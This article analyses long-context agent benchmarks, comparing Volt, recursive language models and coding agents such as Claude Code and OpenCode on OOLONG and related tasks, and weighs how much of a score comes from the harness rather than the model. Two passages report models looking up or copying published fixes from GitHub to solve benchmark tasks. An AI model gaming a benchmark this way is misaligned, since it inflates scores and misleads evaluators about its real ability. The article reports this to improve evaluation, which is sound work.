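Several changes between the two versions could affect long jobs. Anthropic fixed crashes when many subagents ran, and stopped compaction from starting too early on models with large output limits. It also fixed a fault that blocked users when the context window was about 65% full instead of about 98%. It's unclear from the release notes when that last fault appeared, so version 2.1.4 may not have had it. Nobody has shown that any of these changes would alter an OOLONG score. Still, the result applies to a version that was about a month old when the paper appeared, and Claude Code often gets several updates a week.

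### Dynamic workflows

A later change to Claude Code matters much more. In late May 2026, Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows, which are scripts for launching subagents in bulk (Anthropic, 2026). *A harness for every task* gives a reason much like Voltropy's: the default harness has to plan and carry out the work in the same context window, and this can break down. The feature started as a research preview, and *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* now describes it as generally available.

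The documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, explains how it works. Claude writes a short JavaScript program, which runs separately from the conversation. The program can start one subagent for each item in a list and require every answer to fit a schema. Intermediate results stay in the program, so the main model's context receives only the final answer. This is close to what LLM-Map does, with some differences:

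| | LLM-Map | Dynamic workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the loop | Voltropy, in advance | Claude, for each task |
| What handles each item | One model call without tools | A subagent |
| Number running at once | 16 by default | Up to 16 by default |
| Limit on one job | None stated | 1,000 subagents |
| If an answer doesn't fit the schema | Tries again, up to a set limit | Tries up to five times |

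With a limit of 1,000 subagents, a workflow can't give each entry in a long trec_coarse text its own. For the text with 3,182 entries, each subagent would need to take at least four. For a million-token text, each would need to take about 25. In practice the batches might be much larger, because Claude Code's default guideline is to use fewer than ten subagents. The guideline isn't binding, and a user can ask for more.

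So Claude Code can now do something very similar to what probably gave Volt its lead. We can't tell from the February scores whether this closes the gap. The models have also changed, as Anthropic (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2, with a context window of a million tokens, on November 9. Anthropic's building a similar feature gives some support to the idea behind LLM-Map, but it doesn't show how many points the feature is worth.

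Someone who repeats the comparison by just installing the latest version of Claude Code and sending it questions could easily leave out workflows by accident. A user can request a workflow by typing the keyword "ultracode", but since version 2.1.210 the keyword has no effect in a prompt passed from the command line, which is how benchmarks are usually automated. The tester would need to turn on the ultracode setting for the session and give Claude Code permission to start workflows.

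### Independent reruns

Nearly ten months after the paper, no independent rerun of Volt on OOLONG seems to have appeared, only commentary. Three days after the paper's date, Elvis Saravia published a detailed summary that repeats Ehrlich and Blackman's figures without any new test. Saravia also wrongly wrote that Volt's lead shrank after the contaminated tasks were removed, when it almost doubled.

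Voltropy made an independent test easier by releasing Volt's code, and says reproducibility was one of its reasons. But a copy of its repository page explains how to install and configure the agent without describing any scripts for running the benchmark. The page also lists two memory modes, "dolt" and "upward", that the paper doesn't mention. Upward, the default, disables some of the tools for retrieving old material. Anyone repeating the test would have to guess which mode matches the February version, what instructions each agent received, and which tasks to exclude.

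Voltropy could settle the last of these with little effort by publishing each agent's score on every task and marking the excluded tasks. Outsiders could then check the 4.5-point lead without running either agent.

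## Is the comparison fair if the two systems use different models or receive the input differently?

Ehrlich and Blackman at least ran Volt and Claude Code on the same model. The best-known result for recursive language models, a 13% median gain over Claude Code, comes from systems running on different models. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe this gain as "on GPT-5", but Claude Code ran on Opus 4.1, so the gain could come from the method, the model or both. OpenCode ran on GPT-5, and the same calculation against it gives a median gain of about 2.4%.

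How a system receives the text can greatly affect its score. Claude Code's score on one task rose from 0 to 84 when the testers moved a collection of documents from its prompt into a file.

### How a recursive language model works

A recursive language model combines context offloading with calls to other models:

1. The harness stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables from one step to the next. The main model sees the question, the length of the text and directions for reading it.
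2. The model writes code that looks at parts of the text. The harness runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
3. The code can also call a function, often in a loop, that sends a piece of the text to a language model and returns the reply.
4. The model finishes by writing an answer or by naming the variable that holds it.

On a search task, most of the text may never reach a model. In one recorded run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant from 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It searched the documents for words such as "festival", found a promising article, had a model read it, and checked the answer with two more model calls. The run cost about eight cents.

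The harness also sets a recursion depth. At depth 0 the code can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call a plain model, and at depth 2 or 3 it can start further recursive models, each with its own Python session. The 13% figure is for depth 1, the paper's default.

### The tasks and the baselines

The four tasks differ greatly in size, and the one with the fewest questions turns out to matter most:

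| Task | Questions | Input size (tokens) | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | Answer a multiple-choice question about a code repository |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 6 to 11 million | Link facts from several of 1,000 documents |
| OOLONG (trec_coarse) | 50 | 131,000 | Label nearly every entry and count |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | List every pair of users that meets a condition |

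Zhang and colleagues wrote the OOLONG-Pairs questions themselves, using the trec_coarse data. They score the answers with F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs the system listed.

They compared their method with GPT-5 alone, two versions of CodeAct, the coding agents OpenCode and Claude Code, and an agent that repeatedly summarizes what it has read. They ran each coding agent once with the text in the prompt and once with the text in a file. They also used the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder to repeat every run except those with Claude Code.

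### Where the 13% comes from

The relative gain on a task is the new method's score divided by the baseline's, minus one. Here are the gains over both coding agents, using the runs in which they had the text in a file:

| Task | Recursive model, GPT-5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | Gain over Claude Code | OpenCode, GPT-5 | Gain over OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 62.0 | 62.0 | 0% | 64.0 | −3.1% |
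| BrowseComp-Plus | 91.3 | 84.0 | 8.7% | 94.0 | −2.9% |
| OOLONG | 56.0 | 48.0 | 16.7% | 52.0 | 7.7% |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 58.0 | 6.5 | 792% | 4.8 | 1,108% |
| **Median** | | | **12.7%** | | **2.4%** |

With four numbers, the median is the average of the middle two. For Claude Code that is (8.7 + 16.7) / 2 = 12.7, which rounds to the published 13%. The same method reproduces the abstract's 26% gain over the summarizing agent and, to within about a point, its 130% gain over CodeAct, so the team almost certainly calculated the 13% this way.

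The sizes of the largest and smallest gains don't affect a median of four. The headline figure would still be 13% if the recursive model had scored zero on CodeQA, or 8 instead of 58 on OOLONG-Pairs. It therefore reflects neither the tie on CodeQA nor the recursive model's very large lead on OOLONG-Pairs.

Someone choosing a system would learn more from the separate scores. On the first three tasks, the recursive model averages 69.8 and OpenCode 70.0. They differ by only a few questions on each of those tasks, too few to settle which is better. Cao and colleagues also ran a recursive model and a coding agent on GPT-5, and the coding agent, Codex, scored higher. So with GPT-5, the evidence that recursive models outperform coding agents comes almost entirely from the 20 questions about pairs.

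The results favor the recursive method more with Qwen3-Coder, where its median gain over OpenCode is 70%. That gain comes from CodeQA, where it scored 56.0 against 40.0, and OOLONG, where it scored 48.0 against 24.0. OpenCode still led on BrowseComp-Plus, by 58.0 to 44.7. A possible explanation for the difference between models is that GPT-5 works well in almost any harness that lets it run code on a file, while a weaker model needs more help.

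### What a different model does to the comparison

Zhang and colleagues had a sensible reason for running Claude Code on Opus 4.1, since another company's model might have handicapped it. Their results table lists the run under Opus 4.1, but the abstract is misleading because most readers would take "on GPT-5" to cover both systems.

The result can still support a product claim, since a buyer in 2025 could have chosen between these two configurations. It is much weaker evidence for the design. The paper has no score for Opus 4.1 without a harness, so we can't tell how much Claude Code added to the model's performance.

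Changing the model can easily produce a difference as large as the recursive model's 8-point lead over Claude Code on OOLONG. When the team replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-Coder in their own harness, the OOLONG score fell by the same 8 points, from 56.0 to 48.0, and the BrowseComp-Plus score fell from 91.3 to 44.7. Opus 4.1 was probably closer to GPT-5 than Qwen3-Coder was, but this can't be checked from the paper.

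The team could have given both systems the same model, and left Claude Code in its intended form, by running the recursive language model on Opus 4.1. Claude Code may be tied to Anthropic's models, but a recursive language model can use any model that writes decent code. This would have cost more than the GPT-5 runs, though 50 OOLONG questions in Claude Code cost only about $50.

Lumer and Paul show why it helps to report both kinds of run. With GPT-5, their agent beat Codex's published score on synthetic OOLONG by almost ten points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89.77, another eight points higher. If they had published only the Sonnet score, their agent would have appeared to beat Codex by 18 points, though nearly half of that lead would have come from changing the model.

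### Why the lead on pairs is so large

One OOLONG-Pairs question asks for every pair of users who each have at least one entry labeled "numeric value" or "location". The system only has to label each entry once and pick out the users who qualify, because a program can then combine them into pairs. All 20 questions can be solved this way. The amount of reading grows in proportion to the input, while the length of the answer grows with the square of the input.

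In one recorded run, Qwen3-Coder labeled 787 entries in batches of 100, found 131 qualifying users, and built the list of pairs with two nested loops. The answer was then stored in a variable, but the model redid the labeling several times instead of returning it, and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

The answers can be very long: one list in the paper has 10,731 pairs. A recursive model can return such a list by naming a variable, while an agent that answers in an ordinary message has to write out every pair. If an agent listed 300 correct pairs and stopped, it would have found only 2.8% of the total, so its F1 score would be about 5.4 even though it made no errors in the pairs it listed. OpenCode scored 4.8 and Claude Code 6.5.

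That match may be a coincidence, but other scores also suggest that the coding agents had trouble with something besides reading:

- **The recursive model at depth 0** scored 43.9 with GPT-5, though it couldn't call another model. About 39 points of the 53-point lead over OpenCode therefore remain without any recursion.
- **CodeAct with GPT-5** scored 28.4, or 24.7 in its other version, even though it had the text in its prompt. It isn't obvious why the same model should do so much worse in OpenCode.

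Zhang and colleagues describe how the coding agents received the text but not how they had to return a long answer. They name returning answers through variables as one of the three design choices that set their method apart, so they can fairly count it as an advantage. But the advantage would be small if Claude Code could match it by saving its answer to a file. The recursive model did this in a separate reasoning experiment, where only the contents of an answer file counted.

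Calling other models did help on this task. GPT-5's score rose from 43.9 at depth 0 to 58.0 at depth 1, 65.5 at depth 2 and 76.0 at depth 3. It is unclear how much of the lead over coding agents would remain if every system could submit a file.

### Text in the prompt or in a file

Moving the input to a file changed the coding agents' scores more than almost anything else in the paper. Each cell shows the score with the text in the prompt, then the score with the text in a file:

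| Task | Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | OpenCode, GPT-5 | OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 12.0 → 62.0 | 18.0 → 64.0 | 12.0 → 40.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 → 84.0 | 0.0 → 94.0 | 0.0 → 58.0 |
| OOLONG | 40.2 → 48.0 | 32.0 → 52.0 | 36.0 → 24.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 4.8 | 0.0 → 2.1 |

We can learn almost nothing about the agents from their zeros on BrowseComp-Plus. The documents come to at least 6 million tokens, more than 20 times GPT-5's context window, so no model could have received them in a prompt. The agents had tools for searching files, but the documents weren't given to them as files.

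Even when a text fits in the prompt, a script can't process it until the model has copied it into the script. CodeAct's instructions in this test told the model to write any data it needed into its code. The harness also has to send the text again at every step, which leaves less room for work and can raise the cost. On OOLONG, Claude Code cost $3.43 per question with the text in its prompt and $0.98 with the text in a file.

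An agent with the text in its prompt is a weak baseline, so a paper can report huge gains over it. If the team had used those Claude Code runs for the headline, the median gain would have been about 29,000%. They deserve credit for using the stronger version. The 130% gain over CodeAct, however, is measured against the weaker kind of baseline, because CodeAct never had the text in a file or variable.

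The GPT-5 scores let us compare the effects of context offloading and of calls to other models:

| System | Text offloaded? | Can its code or tools call a model? | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct with sub-calls | No | Yes | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | Yes | No | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | Yes | Yes | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

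Offloading accounts for nearly all of the advantage over CodeAct on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Coding agents can also offload, which is probably why OpenCode does well on both tasks. Calls to other models matter more on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the system has to understand every entry.

Moving the text to a file doesn't always improve the score. OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder dropped from 36.0 to 24.0 on OOLONG when the text was no longer in the prompt. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but one possible reason is that a model working from a file can rely on keyword searches, while a model with the text in its prompt receives every entry. For texts that fit in the context window, testers should try both and use the better result as the baseline.

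*Realize What Matters* (2026), a study of reasoning over large document collections, sets up its coding-agent baseline more fairly. The testers loaded the documents directly into the agent's Python environment, much as a recursive model would receive them. They also raised the agent's step limit from the default 20 to 60 after early runs on one benchmark showed that it often needed more than 20.

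### The smaller model and the instructions

The label "GPT-5" is also incomplete for the recursive model, which used GPT-5 to write the code but the cheaper GPT-5-mini for calls on pieces of text. The team chose this split to balance cost and ability. Using the smaller model probably didn't inflate the scores, since GPT-5 should label entries at least as well. The recursive model cost $0.43 per OOLONG question against Claude Code's $0.98, but some of that gap comes from using GPT-5-mini and from the two companies' different prices.

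The summarizing agent also used a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, to write its summaries, which could have lowered this baseline's scores. The team found similar accuracy with GPT-5 on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but a summary that keeps the facts for one search question might still lose the details needed to count thousands of entries. In a November 2026 paper on harnesses, Zhang and colleagues used the same model for the main program and its calls, which makes the results easier to interpret.

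The instructions differed more than the models did. The recursive model's system prompt strongly encourages it to call other models "as much as possible" and to look through the entire text before answering. The prompt includes sample code for splitting a text into pieces, asking a model about each, and combining the replies. None of the examples is about trivia questions, and the wording is the same across the four tasks. But this general advice suits OOLONG very well, because it is easy to make the mistake of searching for keywords there.

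The team also adjusted the prompt for the model. Qwen3-Coder tended to make thousands of calls for simple jobs, so they added a warning to put more text into each call. They don't report any similar tuning for OpenCode.

The prompt complicates even the comparison between depth 0 and depth 1. The depth 0 prompt can't include examples of calling a model, so its main example shows how to search for keywords. The paper reports that Qwen3-Coder without model calls had to rely on keyword rules for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. This is partly unavoidable, but the prompt's example also encouraged it. Some of the 20-point rise on OOLONG between depth 0 and depth 1 with GPT-5 may therefore come from the different examples.

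Alizadeh and colleagues saw a rise of only 2.5 points in their own GPT-5 runs. Most of the discrepancy with the original paper comes from depth 0, where their system scored 14.5 points higher. They used a model to judge whether answers were correct, which may explain part of the difference. They were also promoting a competing method, which runs the program eight times and picks an answer using signs of the model's confidence. On BrowseComp-Plus, their system scored 89.7 at depth 0 and 86.0 at depth 1, which again suggests that search tasks don't need recursion.

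Giving every system the same instructions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because instructions that help one system can hurt another. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made of linked steps, hints about breaking up the work raised the score of a recursive model using GPT-5.2 from 50.6 to 65.6. Similar hints lowered the score of GPT-5.2 on its own from 38.7 to 28.6.

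### A reproduction on other models

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, two open-weight models that the original team had not used. Wang ran 20 questions per condition, once each, on trec_coarse and on S-NIAH, a simpler test of finding one item in a long, unrelated text.

| Test | System | DeepSeek v3.2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
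| S-NIAH | Base model | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Recursive, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| | Recursive, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | Base model | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| | Recursive, depth 1 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| | Recursive, depth 2 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 is weak evidence that recursion helps on hard tasks, although Wang treats it as confirmation. Wang reports in an appendix that the base model found the right answers but received no credit because it explained them at length instead of using the required format. The base model's real ability could be well above 42.1.

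Formatting errors also lowered the recursive systems' scores. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer, rather than the answer itself. Such mistakes may explain part of its drop from 86.6 to 60.0, though they also affect anyone who uses the method with that model.

The length of the texts is a bigger limitation. Wang took the first 20 questions from a set whose texts range from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. OOLONG has 25 questions per text, so all 20 could easily be about one short text. In one recorded answer, the counts are four entries of one type and three of another, which fits a text with a few dozen entries. The main OOLONG test in the original paper used texts with about 3,000 entries.

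Recursive models aren't expected to do well on short texts. In the original experiments, GPT-5 as a recursive model consistently beat GPT-5 alone only on inputs above about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues put the threshold higher, finding that recursion often lowered scores on texts under 131,000 tokens. Kimi K2's result is consistent with both papers and isn't evidence against the claim about long inputs.

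Wang also found the method slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Both models in Wang's test scored lower on OOLONG at depth 2 than at depth 1. In the original test, GPT-5 scored about the same at both depths, but Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's drop to errors in its code, which spread when each call starts another program.

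Other researchers have seen the same dependence on the model. *Forethought* (2026), a paper on a different way of having models write programs, reports that 18% to 34% of recursive runs with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B ended in errors. The rate was 34% on one set of airline tasks, compared with 2% for Kimi K2.6 under somewhat different settings.

Shao and colleagues included recursive language models in their test of context editing with Qwen3.6-27B. On BrowseComp-Plus, summarization was the strongest method apart from their own, so recursion scored no higher than summarization. In the original paper on recursive language models, recursion beat summarization on a version of this benchmark with both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. The two tests differ in too many ways to say which change reversed the order, but GPT-5's results may not carry over to a small model.

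## How much of a score comes from the harness and how much from the model?

A paper that runs its own agent on GPT-5 and Claude Code on Opus 4.1 changes the harness and the model at once. How much this distorts the result depends on whether the harness or the model usually affects scores more, and researchers disagree about that. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind recursive language models, argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that replacing one widely used harness with another changed about as many results as rerunning the same one.

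Teams disagree mostly because they compared different harnesses and models. Mature coding agents seem to differ little at repairing software when they run the same model. The harness can matter much more if it is crude, if the agent is allowed few steps, or if the input doesn't fit in the context window.

### The case for the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that a model receives only what the harness puts in its prompt and retains nothing between calls. If a command fails, the model can react only if the harness reports the failure and keeps the report in the prompt. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still can't act on information missing from its prompt. They conclude that reliability over a long task is a property of the harness. They expect that, among models of similar ability, the choice of harness affects scores about as much as the choice of model, and often more.

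This is a good argument that an agent needs a decent harness, but it doesn't show that the harnesses people actually use differ enough to matter to the score. If all the agents being compared have good harnesses, the harness won't explain why some score higher than others.

The team also ran an experiment. They gave GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. To solve a task, the agent has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Each model ran twice in each of three harnesses that the team built:

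- **Minimal** keeps the whole history in the prompt, up to about 200,000 tokens. It passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool.
- **Improved** summarizes old steps, keeps the prompt under 32,000 tokens, retries tools after temporary failures and reports errors in a fixed format.
- **Full** adds a check after each step, a detector for repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state.

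The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

| | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| **Variance across harnesses** | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

The paper's main result is that the average variance across harnesses, 18.48 for the three models, is 7.8 times the average variance across models, 2.37 for the three harnesses. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and its scores on the three harnesses are 5.7, 1.7 and 7.3 points away from that, so its variance across harnesses is (5.7² + 1.7² + 7.3²) / 3 ≈ 29.6.

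The variance of all nine scores also splits into three parts:

total = model + harness + interaction

19.04 = 0.56 + 16.67 + 1.81

The model part comes from differences between the models' overall averages, and the harness part from differences between the harnesses' averages. The remainder is the interaction, which reflects that a harness can help one model more than another. With so few runs, the remainder also includes a good deal of chance.

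Adding the interaction to the harness part gives 18.48, and adding it to the model part gives 2.37. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that this calculation works for any complete grid. The ratio of the first sum to the second therefore exceeds 1 exactly when the harness part is larger than the model part, however large the interaction is.

### What the ratio of 7.8 depends on

Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked these three models because they had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). This fits their thesis, which covers only models of similar ability, but it also makes a low variance across models very likely. If they had added a fourth model that scored 15 points below the others' average in every harness, the variance across models would have risen to about 44, and the ratio of harness variance to model variance would have fallen from 7.8 to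 about 0.4.

The choice of harnesses also raised the ratio. The team designed the Minimal harness without features it expected to help. Excluding Minimal lowers the ratio to 3.3, which means the harness still affects the score more than the model does, but by much less.

The differences between models are also too small to interpret. Within a single harness, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5 points apart, and two equally good models could easily score 3 or 4 points apart by chance on 100 tasks. The paper reports that two models swapped places between harnesses in six of nine possible cases, but three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. The harness gains are harder to attribute to chance, since every model gained 8.5 to 13 points from Minimal to Full.

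Part of that gain may come from the limit of 50 steps per task. According to the team's logs, the Minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps. On the hardest tasks from the same benchmark, one of their models averaged 55 to 88 steps, depending on the harness.

A tight limit can make a slow harness fail tasks it would otherwise solve, as another calculation by Liu and Han shows. On 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 82.7% in Claude Code, 82.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 82.9% in OpenCode. When they counted every attempt that had written more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5%, 33.7% and 49.2%, which put Claude Code about 20 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

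### The public evidence

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite results from leaderboards and companies. One of their main examples is SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

For both Opus scores, the paper cites a page by Morph rather than a report from whoever ran the tests. Morph sells WarpGrep, a search tool for coding agents, and says on the same page that WarpGrep adds about two more points. Other examples come from LangChain, Vercel and xAI, each describing a harness it had built or improved. These companies may well be right, but they have an interest in showing that harnesses matter, and they are more likely to publish changes that worked.

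The original SWE-Bench Pro also had serious faults. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. One leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked. A harness with web tools could therefore have outscored one without them for reasons unrelated to its design. It is unclear whether this happened with Opus 4.5.

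The independent evidence is stronger. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, which is built for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose agent. The research group Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. So a poorly suited harness can greatly lower a model's score. These results are weaker evidence about the gap between two products that are both built for the job.

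### Seven models in three widely used harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses that people already use: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They reran at least some configurations of every model unchanged. The models ranged from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which can run locally, to Claude Opus 5.5. All seven did the 45 hardest tasks, and four also did the other 447, of which 445 could usually be scored. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix 71% of the time.

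On the 45 hard tasks, each harness came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over all the models, the harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of each other. The larger set puts tighter limits on the difference between harnesses. In eight of its twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

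Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points on the larger set, despite their very different designs. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, gives the model a single command-line tool and never compacts its context. The Minimal harness that scored so badly in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests doesn't compact either, but mini-SWE-agent's results show that an agent can do well on these tasks without compaction, at least when it has enough steps.

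Liu and Han also counted how many of the 45 hard tasks changed from solved to failed, or the reverse, between two runs. The median change was 13% when they reran the same configuration, 13% when they switched the harness, and 26% when they switched the model. Harnesses also didn't seem to be reliably better at particular tasks. On 12 tasks, only one of two harnesses running the same Qwen model succeeded in each of the two rounds, and it was the same harness both times on only five of them.

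At a rate of 13%, two runs over 100 tasks would typically differ by about three points. In the grid by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, none of the nine pairs of runs differed by more than one point. Their paper doesn't explain why the scores were so stable.

Liu and Han's results are good evidence that these three harnesses perform similarly at repairing code. Small differences are still possible, since even 445 tasks are too few to reliably detect a gap below about 5 points on a single model. The results also don't show how a bad harness would affect scores, because all three are competent.

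### The same calculation for other studies

Several other teams have run every model in every harness, so their results can be compared using the same ratio.

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, on the 642 tasks they kept from SWE-Bench Pro. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6% across the harnesses, and Kimi K3 scored between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling's score varied more, from 84.1% in Pi to 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

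The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an individual attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.4%. None of these explained the remaining 65%. The model and harness can still matter, because these figures describe single attempts, which depend heavily on the task and on luck. Of the variance due to the model, the harness or their interaction, about 80% comes from the model and 9% from the harness. Most of these scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for a harness to help.

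*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared harnesses on 50 varied command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. That 8-point gap is four tasks from a single run, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could speed up web applications made of many small services, without a bug report to point to the problem. The study ran three models in three harnesses, three times each, on 65 tasks. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 12.7 points below GLM-5.2 and 9.3 points below Qwen3.7-Max, both clear differences. No two harnesses differed by more than 3.3 points on average, which could be due to chance.

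Wang, Zhao and Ding tested five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks of four kinds. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%.

In the table below, a ratio above 1 means that scores varied more across harnesses than across models. The ratios for Zhang, Xu and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues come from their papers, and the others follow from the published scores:

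| Study | Kind of task | Models × harnesses | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Repairing code | 3 × 3 | 7.8 |
| Liu and Han | Repairing code, 45 hard tasks | 7 × 3 | 0.04 |
| Dan and colleagues | Repairing code | 3 × 3 | 0.22 |
| Vats and Golev | Command-line work | 2 × 3 | 0.69 |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | Speeding up web applications | 3 × 3 | 0.23 |
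| Wang and colleagues | Medical tasks | 5 × 5 | 0.18 to 0.64 |

The range of models explains much of the spread. Liu and Han's models solved between 26% and 82% of the hard tasks on average, so the variance across models was bound to be large. Keeping only the four models that solved between 42% and 53% raises the harness-to-model ratio from 0.04 to about 0.4. Leaving Inkling out of the test by Dan and colleagues raises their ratio from 0.22 to 0.8. The harness can therefore matter nearly as much as the model when the models have similar ability, which is part of what Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim. But in these cases the ratio rises mainly because the models barely differ, and the harnesses don't differ much either.

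There is no general answer to how much of a score comes from the harness. A better harness may help more when choosing between two equally good models, but when deciding whether to replace a weak model with a strong one, it usually makes sense to start with the model.

### Why leaderboards can mislead

Leaderboards cover far more configurations than any of these experiments, but most don't test each model in several harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a model and a harness appear only together, no statistical method can separate their effects on the score.

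In Bulut's analysis of all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38%, and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. Among the 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. With so few runs, the harness share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, gives a more precise answer because over half of its models ran in several harnesses. The model accounted for 88%, the harness for 8%, and the particular combination of the two for 4%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across many benchmarks, where the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects.

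Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with this kind of analysis if harnesses consistently accounted for less than models. Bulut's results point that way, but they don't refute the thesis, because the models compared differ widely in ability. The results do count against reading the thesis as a claim about benchmark scores in general.

### Harnesses that suit one model and not another

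Averages over models can hide large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, Liu and Han found OpenCode 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. The likely reason is a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single response. When Qwen reached this limit in Claude Code, the harness usually prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed.

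Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising the limit on the affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits the explanation but could be due to chance. A model that writes shorter responses would never run into the problem.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best on the hard tasks. It solved 27 of the 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points. This was the largest of 21 such differences, so it probably overstates the true effect, and on the larger set the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Still, testing only one model can be misleading. OpenCode would have ranked last of the three harnesses in a paper that tested only Qwen3.8-27B, but first in one that tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

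The effect of a model setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, the model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses. Bulut gives an older example from the leaderboard of how models can differ within one harness: an agent from the company EPAM produced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result, 53%, and one of GPT-4o's worst, 26%.

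Papers on long-context agents often test a design on only one or two models. Volt's developers, for example, reported a comparison on Opus 4.6 alone. Even if their design caused the 4.5-point lead, the gain with another model might be zero or twice as large.

### Harnesses and cost

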